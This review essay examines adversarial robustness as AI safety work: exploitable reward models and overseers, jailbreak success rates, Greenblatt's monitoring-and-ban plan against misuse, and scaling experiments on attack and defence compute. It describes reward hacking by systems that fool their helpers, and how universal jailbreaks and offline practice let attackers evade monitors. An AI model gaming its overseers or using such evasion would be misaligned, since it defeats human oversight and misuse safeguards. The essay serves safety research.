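# Adversarial robustness as safety work: the argument that AI safeguards need robust models

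## The argument and its two versions

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it intensively since 2013, at first mostly in programs that recognise images. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI paid it comparatively little attention for much of that time. Some of them now argue that it is safety work in its own right, because a safeguard gives no protection if an attacker can defeat it. A safeguard here is any technical measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, or running a monitor (an automated system that reads queries or answers and flags suspected misuse).

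Both versions of the argument start from the observation that current AI systems fail under deliberate attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Adam Gleave and colleagues at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, is about AI systems that help to train or check other AI systems. The attacker in this version is another AI system, or merely the process that trains that system. *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), by Aidan O'Gara, is about people with accounts who misuse the models that companies release.

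### From altered images to jailbreaks

The modern study of the problem began with image classifiers, networks that take the pixels of a picture and return a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture x that a network f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r to the pixels that gave f(x + r) = l. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many of these also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

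The same paper compared random noise with deliberately chosen changes to images of handwritten digits. Noise so heavy that people could barely read the digits reduced accuracy only to 51%, while chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Average-case performance is how often a system is right on the inputs it ordinarily meets, including noisy ones. Worst-case performance is how it does on an input someone chose to do the most damage. A system can have excellent average-case performance and still fail completely in the worst case.

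In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried adversarial training, still the standard remedy, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. It helped, and even lowered one network's error on ordinary digits, but it did not solve the problem. Theorists are still working on the same small changes to images in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

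Language models brought a less constrained kind of attack, in which the attacker can write anything because a malicious prompt doesn't have to resemble an innocent one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had already urged researchers to stop concentrating on invisible changes, since malware writers don't care what their code looks like as long as it gets past the detector. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work only once, on a single request, but a universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to someone with a long project. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the system fail.

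### Helpers that training can exploit

Most proposals for aligning a powerful AI, or getting it to pursue what its developers intend, rely on other AI systems. Gleave and colleagues call the AI that acts in the world the main system, and the AI that trains or checks it the helper. A familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model toward whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training will tend to find that answer because it optimizes only for high scores. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require malice, and the "adversary" may just be the ordinary training algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score.

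How bad this is depends on how well the main system can exploit the helper and how strongly its training rewards doing so. FAR.AI's team used its subjective judgement to rate five families of proposals on both factors.

| Approach to alignment | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
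| Scalable oversight (AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the model copies human demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (copies of an imitation-trained model split up hard questions) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools (tests and inspections of a trained model) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

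Both high ratings arise because the helper's verdict is the training signal, so the main system can do well by fooling the helper. Imitation learning avoids most of this problem because its target is a fixed set of human examples, but this also limits it to around human performance. With amplification, the model has little reason to ask its own copies questions that cause them to make mistakes, but it is well placed to do so, and one corrupted answer could spread through the rest of the reasoning. Auditing tools look safest as long as developers use them only at the end. In practice, a company whose expensive model fails one check will adjust the training and test again rather than discard the model, and each round gives the main system another chance to pass for the wrong reason.

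This matters only if helpers are exploitable. FAR.AI claimed that every current system is exploitable by default. The team knew of no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. In 2022 a leading defence for image classifiers could guarantee the right label on 77.8% of standard test images if the attacker made only a tiny change. If the attacker could make a change three times as large, still too small for people to see, the guarantee covered 54.6%. For comparison, the best undefended classifier got 91% of ordinary images right, and a network from 2012 had managed 62%. Defences also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The same defended system scored 84% on them, a level that undefended systems had reached four years earlier, and Gleave and colleagues called the difference a "robustness tax". They doubted that making systems more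 skilled would remove the problem, partly because they had beaten a superhuman Go program with an adversarial opponent.

They then gave odds on when someone would solve adversarial robustness: 20% before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the whole economy), 45% after it, and 35% never. They counted the problem as solved if no one could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could, for instance, permanently trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade. Even by this low standard, they put the chance that the first transformative systems would be dangerously exploitable at 80%.

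The 20% rested on the possibility of a sudden insight or of steady gains alongside general capability. The 45% rested on the expectation that firms will pay to fix vulnerable AI once much of the economy runs on it, and that AI may do part of the research. Attackers would gain from the same advances, so the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more when both spend more. Cryptography is the hopeful precedent. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, including the American standard of 1975, which was broken in 1999, but its replacement of 2001 was still unbroken when FAR.AI wrote. The 35% rested on the possibility that attack and defence might go on improving together. General intelligence may not prevent this, since cults still persuade intelligent people to hand over their savings.

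FAR.AI's 2023 agenda made a strong case that fragile helper systems are a problem, but it was lukewarm about work to make them more robust. It called the field "relatively crowded" and its tractability uncertain, and advised safety researchers to be selective, favouring neglected areas such as realistic attacks on language models. It preferred fault-tolerant alignment, meaning alignment methods designed to work even if some of the AI systems involved can be exploited. This resembles computer security, where engineers fix holes in programs but also limit what each program can access. A developer could keep the main system from querying the tools that will later audit it, or run several very different helpers in the hope that at least one flags a problem. The developer could also periodically return the main system to an earlier state and retrain it against the improved overseer, which would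 then only have to resist exploits that have already worked once.

### Objections to the helper version

One objection is that adversarial failures mostly look like incompetence. A network that labels many pictures as ostriches because of a few invisible changes has misunderstood something basic, and it is hard to imagine such a network threatening anyone. Gleave and colleagues largely agreed, and even thought the failures were a reason to expect transformative AI later. But they replied that the danger comes from the main system, which may be very capable. A weak helper, such as a reward model, does harm by approving a main system that is bad. This answers the objection as stated, but leaves open whether a main system that has learned to fool a weak reward model is dangerous or just broken.

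Another worry is that robustness research speeds up AI in general. FAR.AI conceded that making a model more capable may be one of the easiest ways to make it more robust. It asked safety researchers to aim at closing the gap between average and worst-case performance, instead of improving worst-case performance by any means. *Safetywashing* (2024), which compared safety benchmarks with general ability across many models, gives this distinction some support. Scores on fixed sets of adversarial inputs rose closely with capability, but robustness to attacks tailored to the particular model correlated with it only weakly. Work on tailored attacks is therefore less likely to just be capability research. However, a weak correlation across existing models doesn't prove that new defences wouldn't also improve capability. It is also weak evidence that capability gains alone won't make models robust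 to tailored attacks.

The most damaging objection came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in comments on the agenda. He argued that a reward model never has to withstand unlimited optimisation. Developers keep collecting human ratings during training, so when training finds an answer that the reward model overrates, raters mark it down and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model needs to be right only about the answers that the current main system gives, and developers already add a penalty that keeps that system close to where it started. On this account, poor robustness only means that developers have to buy more human ratings. If an exploit goes uncorrected, the product gets worse, and the company has a strong commercial reason to notice.

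Gleave first replied that if each exploit needs its own correction, the number of ratings required might grow exponentially, whereas a robust reward model would need only linear growth. He added that adversarial training, which deliberately finds and corrects exploits, had left models vulnerable. He also feared that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while could create something in the model that later training teaches to hide. In a further exchange, he mostly agreed that the worst outcome for ordinary RLHF was a model that moves from one exploit to the next, "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He held his position on scalable oversight, where people cannot correct the model because the work is too hard for them to judge. But he acknowledged that Greenblatt could still be right there if an overseer only needed to recognise strange inputs and answer that it does not know.

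A later experiment fits both men's accounts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a model to produce poor answers that large reward models scored highly. It succeeded reliably, even against a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so size did not protect that model. Adding those answers to the reward model's training made it more robust and reduced reward hacking. This is roughly the fix Greenblatt described, with a model searching for the bad answers.

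Greenblatt seems to be right about settings where people can check the work and a single mistake does little harm. He limited his claim to these low-stakes settings, and thought adversarial training was generally good for avoiding rare, catastrophic failures. The part of the helper version that still holds is narrower than the March 2023 agenda. It concerns helpers whose errors are invisible to people or would do serious harm.

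### People who misuse deployed models

O'Gara's version rests on four premises: misuse could lead to catastrophe, current models do not refuse robustly, the problem will be hard to solve, and progress is still possible. It does not depend on a theory of how future AI will be trained.

O'Gara listed cyberattacks, mass persuasion and biological weapons as possible causes of catastrophe, and found the biological case the most compelling. Students in an MIT class had got around chatbots' refusals and within an hour had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with other help. He granted that the models of 2023 lacked key information and might be no more use to a terrorist than a textbook or a search engine. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the US Congress there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in the missing steps within two or three years.

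As evidence that models did not refuse robustly, O'Gara cited two attacks published that year. The first, developed on other models, succeeded in 46.9% of attempts against GPT-4 and only 2.1% against Claude 2. The second got the model to adopt a different persona and succeeded in 42.5% of attempts against GPT-4 and 61.0% against Claude 2, which would have seemed nearly safe from the first result alone.

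His case that no easy solution was coming drew on a decade of disappointing results up to 2023. Researchers had published thousands of papers, but Nicholas Carlini, who made a career of breaking defences, estimated that about 90% of the published ones were roughly useless. On a simple benchmark where a model sorts small images into ten categories, the most robust systems still failed on three inputs in ten against an attacker with limited freedom. One team had broken thirteen recent defences in a single paper. Another had tested ten methods for detecting attacks and fooled all of them, a result that bears directly on monitors.

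O'Gara also relied on an experiment with text. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier at Redwood Research to stop a story-writing model from injuring its characters. The classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and blocked the fourth if it introduced an injury. The team set it to be extremely cautious, with a false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that a monitor wrongly flags) of around 25%. They could accept that rate because the story-writer could try again. On ordinary text, the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries.

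The team then paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss. Before adversarial training, contractors using a tool that suggested word substitutions needed 13 minutes on average to succeed. Three rounds of adversarial training raised that to 26 minutes, and raised the average for contractors without the tool from 20 minutes to 44. Misses on ordinary text stayed at two or three throughout, so the average-case score did not reflect either the weakness or the improvement. Doubling an attacker's time is a real gain, but half an hour would not deter someone planning a serious crime. O'Gara quoted the team's later verdict that it "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that never let an injury pass. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes to get a grotesque and explicit death past the strict setting. Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of the failures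 came from the classifier's small size, and that a larger one would do much better but leave the situation qualitatively similar.

Most of this record concerns images and attackers who could often inspect the network they were attacking. A company that sells access to a language model is in a better position, since the attacker sees only the answers and the company can watch for suspicious users, ban them and patch what they found. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2021 that limited access might make defence practical, and O'Gara used the same point to support his hopeful premise. Text might prove easier to defend than images, better tests would expose weak defences sooner, and a defence that stops most attackers has value even if experts can break it, because most people cannot invent a new attack. His pessimism about an easy solution is compatible with his optimism about progress, but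 there is a tension between them, because partial defences are less useful the more the threat comes from determined experts.

He made two assumptions explicit. The first is that closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, will have more dangerous capabilities than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Robustness can't stop someone from retraining an open-weight model to do harm. The second is that malicious people will be able to query the closed models. He expected both assumptions to hold for the next few years, and wanted robustness alongside other defenses, such as removing hazardous knowledge from training data and strengthening biosecurity. The first assumption implies that robustness helps only until open-weight models catch up with the dangerous closed ones.

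### What each version predicts

If the helper version is right, larger helpers should remain exploitable, and the gap between average-case and worst-case performance should stay the same or widen as models grow. FAR.AI proposed testing this by comparing how quickly robustness and capability improve with scale. Exploits should also become more common as human ratings become scarcer relative to training. It would be evidence against the worry if robustness improved as fast as capability, or if overseers stayed reliable without correction on work no person could check.

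The misuse version is a prediction that a model able to give serious help with a weapon or a large cyberattack will still give that help to a determined outsider on the day it is released. Gleave (2024), of FAR.AI, later asked in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* whether the first models capable of serious large-scale harm would still fall for relatively simple jailbreaks. O'Gara's premise that progress is possible can be tested by measuring whether universal jailbreaks take more time and skill to find against developers who invest in robustness than against those who don't. His case for that investment would weaken if models became robust without special effort, or if a company could stop misuse without making its models robust. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* presents stopping misuse this way as considerably easier than making models robust.

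## Calculations about monitoring without robust models

Ryan Greenblatt posted the main reply to O'Gara as a comment in December 2023. A month later, Greenblatt (2024) argued at greater length in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* that a company serving a model over the internet could plausibly prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models were no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2. His reason was that the company only needs to catch an attacker once before they get the many useful answers they need.

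### Different plans for biology and hacking

Greenblatt considered a small group of would-be bioterrorists who aren't top experts and would get stuck without help. In this scenario, a model endangers the public by giving them many hours of advice that a human expert would refuse to give. He guessed that the group would need at least hundreds of queries, and the plan in Redwood Research's post depends on that guess.

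The company would first remove virology and synthetic biology from its training data, so that its ordinary model has little knowledge of either. Scientists who need that knowledge would use a separate service, provide a passport or similar identification, and pay perhaps five times the usual price. Several different monitors would check the traffic. Some might process only the question or only the answer, making it harder for one trick to defeat them all. Specialists would then read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1% of the total. Anyone they caught seeking a weapon, or just trying to jailbreak the model, would lose access permanently, and the company would refer suspected terrorists to the FBI. Bans also stop attackers from learning by trial and error, because they may lose access after one failed attempt.

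Hacking differs from biology because thousands of people already do it for pay. Unless a model is far better than they are, it adds to the harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, and that takes a huge number of queries. Greenblatt suggested that a company trying to keep damage below $100 million might only need to stop criminals from getting more than 100,000 cybercrime queries through, assuming each does $1,000 of damage. It can therefore miss far more queries than it could in biology. But it can't move programming skill to a separate service, and it may not be able to check every customer's identity, so bans are weaker. He proposed cheap monitors on all traffic, expensive ones on a sample and on anything suspicious, and human review of perhaps 0.01%. If the estimated damage passed a limit, the company would start checking identities.

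Later experiments partly support his first measure. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that removing weapons information from the training data cut a model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, without hurting its useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported a more durable effect in smaller models, which resisted extensive retraining on the missing material. But those models could still use dangerous information when a search tool supplied it. Filtering makes monitoring easier, but a company still needs monitors if its model can search the web.

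### How much a weak monitor can catch

A monitor that misses most dangerous queries can still be good enough if an attack needs many of them. Suppose the monitor catches each dangerous query with probability p, and an attack needs n queries. The attacker escapes every check with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching the attacker is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In Greenblatt's example, specialists can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, which is effectively a false positive rate of 0.1% because almost all queries are harmless. If the monitor catches only 5% of a competent attacker's queries and the attack needs 100, the company has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker before the attack is complete.

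Greenblatt didn't estimate the cost of human review. If the biology service handled a million queries a day, a 0.1% false positive rate would send specialists 1,000 harmless queries daily. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $16,700 a day, or less than two cents per query handled. Reviewing every query the same way would cost $16.7 million a day. Reviewing only the flagged queries seems affordable, but the specialists also have to recognise the attack. Someone who sent all 100 dangerous queries in one day would add about five to the 1,000 harmless ones under review. If the specialists recognised only half of the dangerous queries flagged, the 99.4% chance of detection would fall to 92%.

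False alarms can also drive away customers. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* imagined a biology student who studies viruses to make vaccines, gets banned by mistake, and moves to a competitor with looser rules. Losing customers this way would give companies a reason to set their monitors less strictly than the calculation requires.

The result is sensitive to both p and n. Only the first row below is Greenblatt's; the others use the same formula with different numbers.

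| Case | Catch rate per query | Queries needed | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's example | 5% | 100 | 99.4% |
| A shorter attack | 5% | 50 | 92% |
| A few answers are enough | 5% | 10 | 40% |
| A jailbreak makes the monitor ten times weaker | 0.5% | 100 | 39% |
| Both at once | 0.5% | 10 | 5% |

To get back to 99.4% against an attack of ten queries, the monitor would need a 40% chance of catching each query. Greenblatt acknowledged in a footnote that between one and thirty queries might be dangerous if a model helped through occasional very good answers. He doubted that such help would matter much, but said this might be a crux. Another commenter supported his plan for the near term but expected it to fail once models surpass human experts, because a few answers could then be enough and governments would have a reason to attack the model. Greenblatt agreed,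 but thought AI might already have transformed the world by then. He was still worried about specialised systems for designing drugs or viruses, but hoped a person could check every request to them.

The number of attackers matters too. With Greenblatt's original numbers, each attacker has a 0.6% chance of getting through, so if 200 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. He anticipated this objection and proposed that if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company should shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable. This would help a lot if the attackers came one after another, because the chance that any of them succeeded before the company caught a fourth would be only about 2%, again by a calculation that isn't his. It would help much less if they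 all came in the same week.

### When one technique beats the monitor every time

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the monitor's chance of catching each query is independent of whether it missed the others. Imagine two monitors that each catch 5% of dangerous queries on average. The first has an independent 5% chance of catching each query, whoever sends it. The second catches every query from one attacker in twenty and none from the other nineteen, who know a technique that evades it. If each attacker sends 100 dangerous queries, the first monitor catches 99.4% of attackers at least once, while the second catches 5%. A test that measures only the average catch rate would give both monitors the same score.

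A universal jailbreak that also evaded the monitors would put a company in the second situation. The rule about FBI investigations would also fail, because it depends on catching people. The company would see few cases and might conclude that few people were trying to misuse the model.

Greenblatt's design is meant to prevent this. He wanted monitors built on different models and different training data, and suggested randomly rewording or omitting parts of each monitor's input so that an attacker couldn't count on the same result twice. He also proposed a demanding test in which a team of biologists and language-model experts, familiar with the general design, would try to get answers to about 50 varied dangerous queries. The plan would pass only if they were very likely to be caught. The team could practise on a copy of the system made from public models, which is important because a ban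 doesn't stop anyone from practising elsewhere.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, tested existing monitors against attackers who prepared offline and found that the attackers evaded every monitor at least 79% of the time, at a false positive rate of 1%. A monitor that still had an independent 21% chance of catching each query would be well above Greenblatt's 5%, though with ten times as many false alarms. Its usefulness would depend heavily on whether the catches were spread across attackers or fell mostly on the less skilled ones, which an average evasion rate doesn't show.

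### O'Gara's reply

O'Gara liked the plan, especially the identity checks and the separate biology model. He objected that its monitors are themselves AI models, so the plan will cost more or work less well if attackers can fool them. Only a plan in which people read every query would gain nothing from robustness.

O'Gara estimated what it would cost to have people read every query sent to a chatbot with a $20 monthly subscription. A user who sends ten queries a day sends 300 a month, which take an hour and a quarter to read at 15 seconds each. This costs $6.25 per user a month if reviewers earn $5 an hour, and $18.75, almost the whole subscription, if they earn $15. For a service as large as Google Search, with about 3 trillion searches a year, he estimated an annual cost of $30 billion at a cent per search, about two-thirds of the profit he attributed to search. He thought a safety-minded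 company might pay this but many others would refuse. His economic argument for robust monitors was that a monitor that could reliably dismiss 99% of queries as safe would cut the cost by 99%.

O'Gara added that attacks often beat detection systems in 50% or even 100% of attempts. Greenblatt replied that this wasn't decisive, because the company needs to catch only a small share of the queries and the attackers in such studies could probably keep trying. O'Gara accepted this about the paper he had cited, but said that other attacks had done about as well against Claude, which had several layers of defence. As far as he knew, Claude's developer didn't ban people for attempting misuse, so nobody had tested the part of the plan that relies on bans.

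O'Gara thought that Claude 2 could probably already meet the 5% requirement. He worried that meeting it would become harder, particularly for models that accept images, where attacks might regularly evade monitors more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt's example used an evasion rate of 95%, so they disagreed about whether defences would continue to meet a fairly low requirement. Greenblatt was more hopeful about images, at least in biology, because a monitor can ignore the picture and judge the model's written answer.

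Greenblatt and O'Gara also agreed that more robust models and monitors would help considerably. Greenblatt denied only that they were necessary, and said that a realistic test could prove him wrong. O'Gara wanted robustness to count as useful safety research, but didn't think it should take up more than 5% or 10% of safety researchers' work. Both arguments cover only models that stay on a company's servers.

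The test they wanted is still uncommon. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and don't fully cover the surrounding ones, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Much of Greenblatt's argument relies on bans and identity checks, which are therefore among the parts with the least evidence.

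### The business case against robust models

Practitioners had made a similar argument about commercial systems such as fraud detectors and spam filters. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023; conference version 2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris compared the harm from attacks with the drawbacks of robustness. Let A be a normal model's accuracy, q the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. If an attack does no more harm than an ordinary mistake, the two models break even when z = Aq. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. This doesn't count its training, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a normal model's.

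They recommended that most companies change the system around the model instead. A company can require a credit card before anyone uses it, add rules written by people, retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of decisions by hand. The company can also use the sample to estimate how common attacks are, which it needs for the calculation. Across eight published cases, they thought robust models were most useful where attackers could study the model itself, because someone had stolen it or because the company had shipped it to customers, as antivirus firms do.

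The same formula gives a different answer for catastrophic misuse. Suppose one input in a million is an attack and robustness lowers accuracy by five points. A robust model then breaks even when a successful attack does about 56,000 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. If an ordinary mistake costs a dollar, the threshold is about $56,000 of damage, and a pandemic would do far more. Raff and colleagues said that robust models may become worthwhile when attacks do far more damage than normal errors. Their conclusion that robustness usually isn't worthwhile therefore doesn't extend to dangerous language models, although their design measures do.

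### Newer versions of the argument

The most developed successor to Greenblatt's calculation uses the attacker's time instead of the catch rate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a developer who pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many they get per hour of effort. A separate team estimates how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the testers' scores. The developer then estimates whether the effort would deter a novice with less than $30,000. Testing continues after release so the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes a set limit.

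This method handles correlated failures better than the formula does. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak will get the remaining answers in very little extra time, and the results will show that. But it works only if the testers are better than the real attackers, and it doesn't cover experts or governments.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a dangerous query, since a user can spread a harmful project over requests that look innocent individually. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. The best monitors distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, but every monitor did poorly when it had to raise the first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The tests also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts.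 Greenblatt's limit was 0.1% of queries, and he needed the alarm to come before the attacker had finished.

Companies have adopted much of his approach. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training a model to refuse isn't yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and separate monitors are now standard for the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" and described several layers of defence, including a search for patterns of misuse after the fact. To miss fewer attacks, the company set its cybersecurity monitors to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless.

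That is stricter than Greenblatt's plan for hacking, which tolerated many misses because he assumed the model would mainly make human labour cheaper. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A few answers from such a model could help an attacker more than thousands of routine ones, which makes hacking more like the biological case. In its later account of the safeguards, Anthropic said it expected to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5, including legitimate work, until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

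## Controlled experiments on whether scale brings robustness

AI safety researchers have often assumed that models will become robust on their own as they improve. If adversarial failures are mostly due to incompetence, more competent systems should have fewer of them. Image recognition research offers some support for this, since deeper networks and more training data have both made classifiers harder to fool. In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* proposed comparing robustness with capability using scaling laws, which are curves showing how performance changes as a system's size or training grows. If the robustness curve is shallower than the capability curve, the gap between them will keep widening, and if it is steeper, the gap will eventually close.

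Robustness is hard to compare across model sizes because, unlike a score on a fixed exam, a model's attack success rate depends on how much compute the attacker uses. The most informative experiments have therefore measured how much compute both the attacker and the defender use.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs test whether skill is enough to make a system robust, under conditions that favor the defender. They play far better than any person, they learned by playing an opponent that was trying to win, and an attacker can only place stones or pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program to beat it. This adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its parameters. It started by playing randomly and trained against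 increasingly strong versions of KataGo.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't look ahead. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely. The team then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using just under 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The second adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

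Amateurs can beat the second adversary at Go. It wins against KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The adversary also won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

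In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted one of them, starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The defended program stopped losing to the original adversary. But after further training that used 8% as much compute as the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same trick. Another adversary won 91% of games with an unrelated trick when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

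For the second defence, the team alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the old design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of games with the same amount of search. People find the variants of the ring attack much alike and about equally easy to counter, but the programs had to learn each one separately.

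These results show that superhuman skill isn't enough for robustness, at least in Go. They are weaker evidence that scale doesn't help, because the experiments didn't compare small and large versions of the same program. The defences also made attacks harder. The weakness may come from how these programs learn. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent with the same blind spots. Language models learn mostly from human text, so they need separate experiments.

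### Language models from small to medium

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled experiment on whether scale brings robustness. The experiment used two families of open-weight models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which together ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The Pythia models are older, but they were all trained on the same text, which makes them good for isolating the effect of size. Qwen2.5 is newer and much more capable.

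Six of the seven tests were classification tasks, where a wrong answer is easy to identify. The models had to detect spam, tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. The seventh test measured whether Qwen2.5 models would answer harmful requests. The team counted an attack as successful only if the model had behaved correctly before it, which excluded mistakes the model would have made anyway. All three attacks were automated and added a short string to the text. One guessed at random, another used the model's internal calculations to guide its search, and the third searched without them.

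Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more robustly under attack, but they had been through safety training, so size was not the only factor.

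Chance explains some of the inconsistency. FAR.AI's earlier report on the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), found that random details of training could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Its explanation was that training can settle on many solutions that do equally well on ordinary inputs, and nothing in ordinary training favours the ones that also hold up under attack.

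The attacker's returns were much more regular. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b,

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. This means that the odds of success grow as κ to the power a. Suppose that a is 1 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. Ten times as much computation raises its success rate to about 9%, a hundred times to 50%, and a thousand times to 91%. A success rate near zero may therefore only show that the tester stopped early.

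Adversarial training improved robustness far more than size did. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of examples from the pool and ordinary ones. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. This took little computation compared with building the models. On spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as a Pythia model's original training cut one attack's success from 50% to under 10%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved, so there was little sign of the "robustness tax" that FAR.AI had described for images.

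Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required much more. Needing fewer rounds matters most when adversarial examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them.

The protection was also narrow. Models trained against the guided attack did resist the third attack, which is weaker. But when the team moved the added string from the end of the text to a point nine-tenths of the way through, small models lost much of their protection, while large ones kept most of theirs. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning. The models had learned to handle a string in roughly one place, much as KataGo had learned to handle one shape of ring. Larger models generalised further, which supports the hope that scale brings robustness, but an attacker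 can choose a change too large for even these models to handle.

### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also estimated how the attacker's costs respond to the defender's spending. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input. On a graph with logarithmic axes the results were close to straight lines, which corresponds to

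A = kDˢ,

where k is a constant for a given model and s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, doubling D would double A, and an attacker who also doubled their spending would be no better off. For every model they studied, s was below 1.

If s = 0.5, for example, and the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only 10 times as much to keep the same 2% chance of success. An attacker who also uses 100 times as much therefore has 10 times what they need, and if a is 1 in the earlier formula, their chance of success rises to about 17%. To hold that attacker to 2%, the defender would have to use 10,000 times as much compute as at the start. Howe and colleagues found that the slope was even worse for defenders when the attack differed from the one used in training.

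This is less encouraging than the earlier results Gleave reported in October 2024, in which the computation needed for attack seemed to rise in proportion to the computation used for defence. Even then, defence took orders of magnitude more computation than attack. He thought that might be tolerable for a large company, which has far more computing power than a nonprofit.

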